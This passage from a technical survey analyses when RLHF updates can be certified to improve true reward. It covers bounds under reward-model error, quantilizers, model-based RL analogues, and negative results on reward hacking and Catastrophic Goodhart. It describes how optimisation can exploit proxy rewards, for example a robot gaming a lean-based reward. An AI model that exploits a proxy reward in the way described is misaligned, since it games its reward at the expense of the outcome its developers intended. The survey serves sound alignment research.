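In a mixture update, the new policy follows some other policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise, so the proxy gain, the rise in error and the true gain are all exactly proportional to $\alpha$. In the example, moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability from A to C raises the proxy reward by $2.6\alpha$ but lowers the true reward by $0.4\alpha$, so no choice of $\alpha$ improves the true reward.

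The bound can certify a step only if

$$\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi') - J_{\hat r}(\pi)}{\mathrm{TV}(\pi',\pi)} > \Delta,$$

so the proxy gain per unit of TV has to exceed the error spread. For the three updates in the example, the ratio is 0.68, 2.56 and 2.49, and the spread is 3, so the bound certifies none of them. That is the right verdict on the second and third updates but too cautious for the first.

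By the same argument as for the error, the proxy gain on the left-hand side is at most the spread of the proxy scores times TV. If the error spread is as large as the score spread, the bound can never certify a step. A developer needs evidence that the true and proxy rewards agree with each other, because knowing their ranges isn't enough. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so its spread could be 2, while the proxy gain per unit of TV is at most 1.

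Even a finite spread is an assumption. Mroueh points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer, so their scores have no upper limit. Developers can clip the scores, which bounds the error if the true reward is also bounded.

### Light-tailed error and KL

A second bound replaces the hard limit on error with a condition on how rarely large errors occur. It rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from information theory. For any $\lambda > 0$,

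$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \Vert \pi) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\lambda(e - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e])}\big]\Big).$$

The exponential inside the average has the reward error in its exponent. For the proof, let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that multiplies each of $\pi$'s probabilities by $\exp(\lambda e)$ and rescales. Expanding the logarithm in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \Vert \pi_\lambda)$ gives

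$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \Vert \pi_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \Vert \pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] + \log \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\lambda e}],$$

and rearranging this gives the inequality.

Now assume that the error is sub-Gaussian under the old policy, so that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Formally, the logarithm in the first inequality is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ then gives

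$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \Vert \pi)}.$$

Mroueh states this result for the reward, but the proof works for any function of the response, including the error. For somewhat heavier tails, which he calls sub-gamma, the bound gains an extra term proportional to KL. If the tails are so heavy that the exponential average is infinite for every $\lambda$, the inequality gives no finite bound.

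For small steps, KL shrinks with the square of the step, so its square root is again first order. An error with spread $\Delta$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma$ at most $\Delta/2$, so the bound becomes $\Delta\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the previous total variation bound gives the same expression.

The parameter $\sigma$ can be much larger than the error's standard deviation. Under the reference policy in the example, the standard deviation is 0.095, but the smallest valid $\sigma$ is about 0.81. Answer C causes the difference because it adds little to the variance but a great deal to the exponential average. A developer who used the measured standard deviation in place of $\sigma$ would calculate a limit of 0.26 on the rise in error after three updates, when the actual rise is 1.90.

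Mroueh also gives an upper bound on the gain in true reward in terms of the gain in proxy reward. The bound helps explain why the true reward can fall behind the proxy, but an upper bound cannot show that an update is safe.

### Average error and chi-squared

The first two bounds need a limit on the largest errors or on their tails. Developers more often measure an average error on held-out data, and chi-squared divergence shows how such an average carries over to a new policy. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the policy that generated the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

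$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi'}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e\right] \le \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi' \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The first factor is $1+\chi^2$ because this is the average squared probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use the same quantity as their measure of coverage in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, but write it as $1 + 2D$ because they define the chi-squared divergence $D$ with a factor of one half. They argue that KL, unlike this quantity, does not measure how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference data carries over to a new policy.

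This inequality limits the new policy's error, not the rise in error, so it isn't zero when the policy stays the same. A version that can serve as $B$ uses the error's variance. The ratio $\pi'/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averages to 1 under the reference policy, so subtracting the mean from both factors gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi' \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e)}.$$

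After one update in the example, $\chi^2$ is 0.13 and the bound is 0.034. The proxy gain is 0.037, so the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.003, close to the actual 0.004. After three updates, $\chi^2$ is 401. Its square root is about 20, and multiplying that by the standard deviation of 0.095 gives a bound of 1.90.

The calculation uses the exact variance, which a developer has to estimate from samples. Answer C appears once in a thousand reference answers, so a test set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case, the measured error would be zero and the bound would certify every update. To use the bound safely, a developer needs an upper confidence limit on the variance, which requires an assumption about errors too rare to appear in the sample.

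### A cap on the probability ratio

The fourth bound limits how much more likely any response can become. Suppose no response is more than $1/q$ times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy, and suppose the reward model never underrates a response, so $e \ge 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] = \sum_y \pi'(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e(y) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e].$$

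This bound needs only the average error on reference responses, with no variance and no upper limit on individual errors.

Quantilizers enforce such a cap directly. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks responses by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, instead of choosing the response with the highest proxy reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that, for $q = 0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times that of sampling from the base distribution.

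In the example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ and the reference policy as its base picks C with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.99. Its proxy reward is 0.624. The average error on the reference policy is 0.003, so the quantilizer's expected error is at most $0.003/q = 0.03$, which guarantees a true reward of at least 0.594. Its actual true reward is exactly 0.594, compared with 0.499 for the reference policy and 0.504 after the first KL-penalised update. The quantilizer does better because it uses only the ranking of the answers, so C would be no more likely if its score were 300 instead of 3. If $q$ is below about 0.006, however, the quantilizer does worse than the reference policy, and at $q = 0.001$ it always picks C.

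The table compares the bounds in the example. All values are changes from the reference policy. In the last row, the cap is the largest probability ratio after each update.

| | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0.037 | 0.333 | 1.593 |
| Actual rise in error | 0.033 | 0.378 | 1.899 |
| Bound from error spread and TV | 0.164 | 0.448 | 1.899 |
| Bound from KL, with $\sigma = 0.81$ | 0.176 | 0.819 | 2.205 |
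| Bound from chi-squared and error variance | 0.034 | 0.379 | 1.899 |
| Bound from the probability ratio | 0.033 | 0.378 | 1.899 |

Only the last two bounds certify the first update, and none of the four certifies the policy after two or three updates, which is correct. The last two are so tight because all the error is on one rare response, whose probability grows the most. They could be much looser if the errors were spread over many responses.

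A KL penalty only weakly limits how much a policy can raise a response's probability. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards range from 0 to $R$ and the penalty coefficient is $\beta$, the best KL-penalised policy can raise it by a factor of up to roughly $\exp(R/\beta)$. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to the order of $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 3$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the two expressions are about 8,100 and 10.

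*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar guarantee for an agent that observes incorrect rewards in corrupt states. The agent picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. If 100 states qualify, 10 of them are corrupt and $\delta$ is 0.9, its expected long-run average true reward is at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. An agent that always went to the state with the highest observed reward could end up in a corrupt state with a true reward of zero.

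### When only standing still is safe

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the direction of the errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which strategy has the best worst case under three assumptions. In each case, the average error on the base distribution is at most $k$:

| Assumption about individual errors | Strategy with the best guarantee |
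|---|---|
| The proxy never underrates a response by more than $c$ | Quantilizing |
| The proxy never overrates a response by more than $c$ | Full optimisation or copying the base distribution |
| No limit in either direction | Copying the base distribution |

In the first case, the expected error is at most $k/q + c(1-q)/q$, which reduces to the earlier bound when $c = 0$. The second row includes full optimisation because even the highest-scoring response is overrated by at most $c$ in that case.

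The last row has a short proof. Any policy that differs from the base distribution $\pi$ must make some response $y$ more likely. Let the error be a large number $m$ at $y$ and a negative constant everywhere else, chosen so that the average under $\pi$ is zero. The rise in error from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is then

$$m \cdot \frac{\pi'(y) - \pi(y)}{1 - \pi(y)},$$

which grows without limit as $m$ grows. Without a bound on individual errors, on their tails or on their variance, the only certified update is therefore no update.

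Carey also tested quantilizers on three altered control tasks. In one, a hopping robot should move forwards, but the proxy reward measures how far it leans. On each task, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Quantilizers beat it on all three, but they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task and did slightly worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, where quantilizers did not beat imitation. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policies in the theorems.

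For language models, the cap also has to apply to whole responses. If a quantilizer worked token by token with $q = 0.9$, each token could become about 1.11 times as likely, and a 100-token response about 37,600 times as likely. MIRI reports a related weakness, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Two anchors

RLHF can limit KL in two ways. In TRPO, Schulman and colleagues limit each update's KL from the latest policy, while the usual RLHF penalty applies to KL from a fixed reference policy. TRPO's limit controls the surrogate's error, but the reward model's error depends more on the distance from the reference policy, because developers usually train and test the reward model on responses from policies near it.

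Limiting the KL of each update does not limit the total KL from the reference policy. For small steps, KL behaves like a squared distance, so ten steps in the same direction, each with a KL of 0.01, give a total KL of about 1, although their KLs sum to only 0.1. In the example, the KLs of the three updates are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.70, which sum to 0.92, but the KL from the reference policy to the final one is 3.74.

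Each exact update multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so $N$ updates multiply them by $\exp(N\hat r/\beta)$. A single optimisation with a fixed reference penalty of $\beta/N$ gives the same result. Re-centring therefore weakens the effective penalty with every update, and with enough updates the policy puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

Clipping the scores only delays this. If the developer limits C's score to 1, three updates raise the true reward to 0.527, but after twenty it has fallen to 0.087.

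Adding a fixed reference penalty to each update changes the policy that training converges to. If the reference penalty's coefficient is $\beta$, that policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, and the per-update penalty affects only the speed of convergence. In the example, $\beta = 1$ leads to the policy in the row for one update, and $\beta = 1/3$ leads to the policy in the row for three. The true reward is highest near $\beta = 1.2$ and falls below its starting value when $\beta$ is less than about 0.75, but neither value can be estimated from the proxy rewards alone.

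The reference penalty also has a direct link to the true reward. Setting $\lambda = 1/\beta$ in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and assuming sub-Gaussian error on the reference policy, gives

$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \big[J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The bracket is the RLHF objective's gain over the reference policy. Under this assumption, maximising the RLHF objective also maximises a lower bound on the true reward. At the reference policy, the bound is $\sigma^2/2\beta$ below the true reward, so it isn't a minorizer, and the objective must rise by more than that amount before the bound guarantees any improvement.

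Whether it can do so depends on the reward model. If the proxy scores are normally distributed on the reference policy with standard deviation $s$, the largest possible value of the bracket is $s^2/2\beta$. The certified true gain is then

$$\frac{s^2 - \sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is positive only if the scores vary more than the errors do. Changing $\beta$ scales this number but never changes its sign. A stronger KL penalty therefore cannot rescue a reward model whose errors vary as much as its scores. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the bracket is at most 0.014 and the constant is 0.325, so the bound certifies nothing.

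### The same problem with a learned environment

This problem arose earlier in model-based reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a neural network to predict how the environment responds to actions, then improves the policy on simulated experience. RLHF is close to the reverse case, because the reward is learned but the transitions are known exactly, since the next state is the text so far plus one token.

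Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, include the model's error explicitly in their bound. Let $\eta$ be the policy's return in the real environment and $\hat\eta$ its return in the learned one, with no reward larger than $r_{\max}$. Their Theorem 4.1 is

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

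Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the old policy that collected the data. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the average total variation distance between predicted and real outcomes under the old policy, at the time step where this average is largest. In this paper the network predicts rewards as well as states, so $\epsilon_m$ covers errors in both.

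As with reward error, the penalty is first order in the policy change, and part of it remains when the policy doesn't change. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_m = 0.01$, that part alone is 198, although no return can exceed 100.

Janner and colleagues conclude that improving the simulated return by more than the penalty guarantees a real improvement. This holds if the developer measures the improvement from the current policy's real return. If the learned environment underestimates that return, an improvement measured from the simulated return may not be enough. RLHF doesn't allow the corresponding comparison because the proxy's zero point is arbitrary, so the true-gain identity uses changes in reward and error instead of their levels.

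Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove monotone improvement in the real environment. Their algorithm chooses the policy and the model together to maximise the simulated return minus a discrepancy bound, which must be zero when the model is exactly right. If the true environment is among the available models, the algorithm could pair it with the current policy and score exactly the current real return. The best pair scores at least as high, so the real return cannot fall. Luo and colleagues use "reference policy" to mean the latest policy, on which they re-centre the bound every round, so the term doesn't have its RLHF meaning.

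The proof makes two demanding assumptions, that the set of candidate models contains the true environment and that the algorithm solves the joint optimisation. Estimating the discrepancy also requires data from the real environment. RLHF would correspondingly need a set of reward models that contains the true reward, and new human judgements of the latest policy's responses in every round.

Bounds of this kind can be too cautious to use. Janner and colleagues also derived one for simulations that branch off from real states and run for $k$ steps. Taken literally, it is highest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all, because the theory allows the model to be completely wrong in states the old policy didn't visit. So they measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly for models trained on more data, and using the measured rate in the bound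 justified short simulations. Their algorithm uses these and learns from less real data than earlier model-based methods. However, the measured rate replaces a worst-case assumption with an extrapolation, so the result is no longer guaranteed for every possible error. A developer could measure reward error in the same way, by collecting human judgements at several distances from the reference policy.

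*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) objects that these bounds explain how to train a model but not when to rely on it, and that their penalty on policy change would remain even if the model were almost perfect. The reward-error bounds avoid the second problem because each one multiplies the policy change by a measure of the error, so it is zero when the error is zero.

Model-based reinforcement learning has an advantage that RLHF lacks. Total variation between predicted and real outcomes is at most 1, so with bounded rewards the damage from a wrong model is finite. When to rely on the model is still an open question. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, stop counting simulated rewards when a learned signal suggests that the simulation has reached unfamiliar states. They do not claim that the signal identifies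 wrong predictions, and they leave its usefulness to be determined by experiment.

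## Proofs and counterexamples showing that closeness is not enough

The bounds on true reward in the previous section all rely on assumptions about the reward model's error, such as a limit on its spread or tails. Several negative results show that, without such assumptions, the true reward can fall or fail to rise even when the policy stays very close to the reference policy or the reward model is very accurate on its test data.

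### When every proxy gain is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable otherwise. With an unhackable proxy, a proof of monotone improvement would carry over to the true reward, because raising the proxy return could not lower the true return.

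In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

The first proxy is safe only because the robot's choices are deterministic. Suppose the robot can also choose at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5 each. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

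Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

The proof is geometric. For a single prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, which is linear in the policy's probabilities. The policies with a given expected true reward therefore form a flat surface, and so do those with a given expected proxy reward. If the two surfaces through a policy cross, they divide the nearby policies into four regions, one of which has higher proxy reward and lower true reward. If they don't cross, they coincide, and the two rewards increase either in the same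 direction, which gives identical rankings, or in opposite directions, which makes them hackable. The same argument works for tasks with many steps if the probabilities are replaced by visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state.

In RLHF, if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, an unhackable and non-trivial proxy must have the form

$$\hat r(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

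The scale $a$ must be the same for every prompt, though the constant $b$ can vary. This condition is much stricter than requiring the reward model to rank responses correctly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The reward model ranks every pair correctly. But a policy that always writes the middle response has a higher proxy reward (0.9) than a policy that writes the best response 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time (0.8), even though its true reward is lower (0.5 compared with 0.8).

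A trust region doesn't help, because any KL limit above zero allows an open set of policies around a policy that gives every response some probability. For example, suppose a policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. Moving 0.0008 of probability from the best response and 0.0002 from the worst to the middle one raises the proxy reward by 0.0001 and lowers the true reward by 0.0003. A smaller trust region limits the size of the loss but doesn't rule one out. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help either.

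Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover real language models. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a version of the argument that extends more easily to networks. If some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, the two rewards are hackable. A proxy is therefore unhackable only if its gradient with respect to the network's parameters points in the same direction as the true reward's wherever both gradients are non-zero. A learned reward model is very unlikely to meet that condition.

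Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that for a finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually turn the true reward into its opposite and stop when two policies with different true returns first have equal returns. The theorem fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, a small gap that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects. The result could apply to a developer choosing among a fixed list of saved checkpoints, but it doesn't show how to find an unhackable proxy without knowing the true reward.

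Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or training would never move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small losses, or weighting pairs of policies by how likely training is to encounter them. Their theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee for an imperfect proxy but doesn't show how much harm the proxy will do.

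### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, with almost no change in true reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The result requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so $e^{sx}P(\hat r > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. The constructed policy moves a little probability to responses that score above a high threshold $t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of $t$ unchanged. If these responses had total probability $q$ and now have probability $p$, the proxy reward rises by roughly $pt$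 or more, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about $p\log(p/q)$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so $p can be small enough to make the KL divergence negligible and still large enough to make the gain in proxy reward very large.

For example, suppose the reward error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1, and the new policy produces responses with error above the threshold $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$. The last column assumes that the true reward is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, so its mean can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in either direction, by the KL bound in the previous section.

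| Threshold | Probability above it, reference policy | Probability above it, new policy | KL | Rise in average error | Largest possible change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.8 | 1.45 |
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.01 | 0.220 | 150 | 0.66 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001 | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0.095 |

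Down the table, the policy gets closer to the reference policy in KL while its proxy reward grows a thousandfold. Chi-squared divergence, by contrast, rises from about $10^4$ in the first row to $10^{16}$ in the last.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished response. A policy that chooses one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over finished responses, including the reweighted one in the construction. The usual RLHF objective then has no maximum, whatever the penalty coefficient $\beta$, because some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. A per-update KL limit doesn't exclude these policies either. The KL in the last row is only about 0.0001 in the direction TRPO uses, from the old policy to the new one. TRPO's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the advantage is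 bounded, and a heavy-tailed reward makes it unbounded.

### Light tails and independence

The outcome is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best KL-penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed on the reference policy, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best policy at coefficient $\beta$ raises the true reward by $1/\beta$ and the error by $4/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the proxy reward rises by 10 and the true reward by 2. Four fifths of the apparent gain is error, but lowering $\beta$ always raises the true reward.

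The theorem requires slightly lighter tails than the paper states. Exponential tails are light under the paper's definition, but when the error is exponentially distributed, the penalised objective has no maximum if $\beta$ is small enough.

Independence matters more, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model is unbiased at every level of true reward. Yet almost all responses with proxy rewards above a high threshold are mediocre ones with large errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it approaches 1 (the paper gives 0), whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would grow without limit.

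### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that generated the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

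These tests would probably detect a distribution like the one in the table, since about 16 of 16,000 samples would have errors above 10, but they would almost certainly miss a group of badly overrated responses with a total probability of one in a million. The tests also measured the proxy reward rather than its error. Kwa and colleagues consider the proxy reward a strong but indirect indication of the error.

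*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for. The researchers had to create heavy tails artificially to study them. In other experiments with adversarial token sequences, weaknesses in the reward model did produce heavy-tailed scores. Whether the tails are light may therefore depend on which responses the policy explores.

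Even if the tails are heavy, they may be only mildly so. Zhang and colleagues analyse a procedure that picks the highest-scoring of $n$ samples with probability proportional to $1/\log n$ and otherwise picks one at random. If the probability of a score above $x$ is $e^{-\sqrt x}$, the average score grows in proportion to $\log n$, while the KL-based measure of selection stays bounded. KL again fails to limit the average score, but increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million only about doubles that score.

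*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" differently. It assumes bounded scores and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, so its heavy-tailed prompts are not cases of catastrophic Goodhart.

Clipping the scores prevents the extreme form of the problem, because a bounded reward cannot rise without limit. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its scores are already bounded, though the bound may be too large to help. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce its own error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. Ordinary over-optimisation can also still occur with clipping, as in the previous section's three-answer example.

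### Low test error with high regret

A policy optimised against a bounded reward model can perform badly even if the model's average error is tiny. Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and one response with a true reward of 0 makes up 0.1% of the data. The reward model scores that response 1.1 and every other response correctly. Its average error is 0.0011, and it ranks at least 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs correctly. A policy that maximises the score always produces the misscored response. The policy's regret, the true reward it loses relative to the best policy, is 1, the largest possible.

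For any target test error, if a bad response is rare enough in a fixed data distribution, some reward model has an error below the target and still leads to the maximum regret. Researchers call this an error-regret mismatch. Correlation between the proxy and quality is not enough either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case in which the reward correlates positively with acceptability on baseline samples but gives its highest score to a rare output with the lowest acceptability.

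A KL penalty makes the mismatch harder to produce but doesn't rule it out if scores are unbounded. Let the reference policy generate the data and write the bad response with probability $q$. The best KL-penalised policy then writes it at least 99% of the time if its score is

$$1 + \beta \log\frac{99}{q}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $q = 0.001$, the score is 12.5 and the average error is 0.0125. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the score is 19.4 and the average error is 0.00002. A rarer response needs a higher score, but the score grows only logarithmically in $1/q$, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

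Low error does suffice if the data cover every response well enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error and $p_{\min}$ the smallest probability of any response in the data. The regret of choosing the highest-scoring response is at most the sum of the errors on that response and on the best response, and this sum is at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. This bound is impractical for language models. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below $10^{-31}$.

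Limiting both the scores and the policy gives a more useful condition. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the limit on probability ratios from the previous section implies that the best KL-penalised policy has an average error of at most $e^{1/\beta}\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error on reference data. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so with a weak penalty the bound is useful only if the reward model is extremely accurate on reference data.

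### How ordinary training can produce such a reward model

The reward models in these examples are deliberately bad, but fitting comparisons by maximum likelihood can produce similar ones. In Zhu and colleagues' three-response example in the first section, a response that wins its only comparison by chance receives an unbounded score. A KL penalty cannot correct this, because the penalty for always generating that response is finite. If the reference policy generates it with probability 0.001, the KL divergence is only 6.9.

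More data helps only if it includes more comparisons of the rare response. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every dataset size $n$ above 500 there is a three-response problem in which the fitted model's loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's loss by any chosen amount, with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, a comparison involves the rare response with probability $1/n$. The dataset contains exactly one such comparison with probability of about 0.37, and the worse response wins it with probability 0.27, so both happen with probability of about 0.10. The guarantee that maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards doesn't apply, because it requires the comparison scheme to stay fixed as the dataset grows.

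With many rare responses, a mistake of this kind becomes almost certain. If ten responses are each compared once with a response whose true reward is higher by 1, the probability that at least one of the ten wins is about 96%.

Real reward models are less fragile in one respect, because they are neural networks that score a response partly from what they learned about similar ones. Developers also stop training early. Zhu and colleagues cite the finding from InstructGPT that a reward model's test loss can rise after one pass through the data. Early stopping keeps the scores finite, but it doesn't add the missing comparisons.

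### Which policies does training reach?

These counterexamples all show that a bad policy exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed KL penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL than to settle on one of their low-KL policies.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses the path of policy-gradient training in a simplified model with one prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy. The softmax turns a score for each response, called a logit, into a probability. A response's direct effect on its own logit is proportional to its current probability times its advantage. A rare response therefore has little influence at first, even if the reward model badly overrates it.

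If the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of responses with a small enough initial probability, training on either reward provably produces nearly the same policy for a limited time. The required probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee covers only a short period. Suppose the set has an initial probability of one in a million, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the responses have separate parameters of unit scale. The two policies are then guaranteed to stay within a total variation distance of 0.01 for about 0.92 units of training time. No logit can change by more than 0.46 in that time, so the policy has hardly moved. The policies may stay close for much longer than the bound guarantees.

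This protection also depends on the optimiser. In the previous section's three-answer example, the reward model overrates answer C, which has a probability of 0.001. If each answer has its own parameter, an ordinary gradient step raises C's logit about 20 times more slowly than the logit of B, the better of the two common answers. TRPO's update direction cancels the gradient's factor of each answer's probability, so with exact gradients it raises C's logit about 26 times faster than B's. With sampled gradients, TRPO can respond to C directly only if C appears in the batch. The result from Shang and colleagues is therefore more reassuring about ordinary policy gradients than about the trust-region method with the improvement proof.

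Some reward errors help training. Shang and colleagues consider a best response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and several bad ones with −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, a policy trained on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. This proxy is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, yet training on it reaches a high true reward sooner than training on the true reward does.

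A reward model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the result of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, training with a reward model at the first level can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with one at the second, even if the first level is higher. The slower model gives similar scores to most of the responses the policy initially writes, so its training signal is weak even if it ranks them correctly.

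Shang and colleagues tested their theory by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that are harmless under their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently improve the prediction, so errors on those responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain poorly in these experiments.

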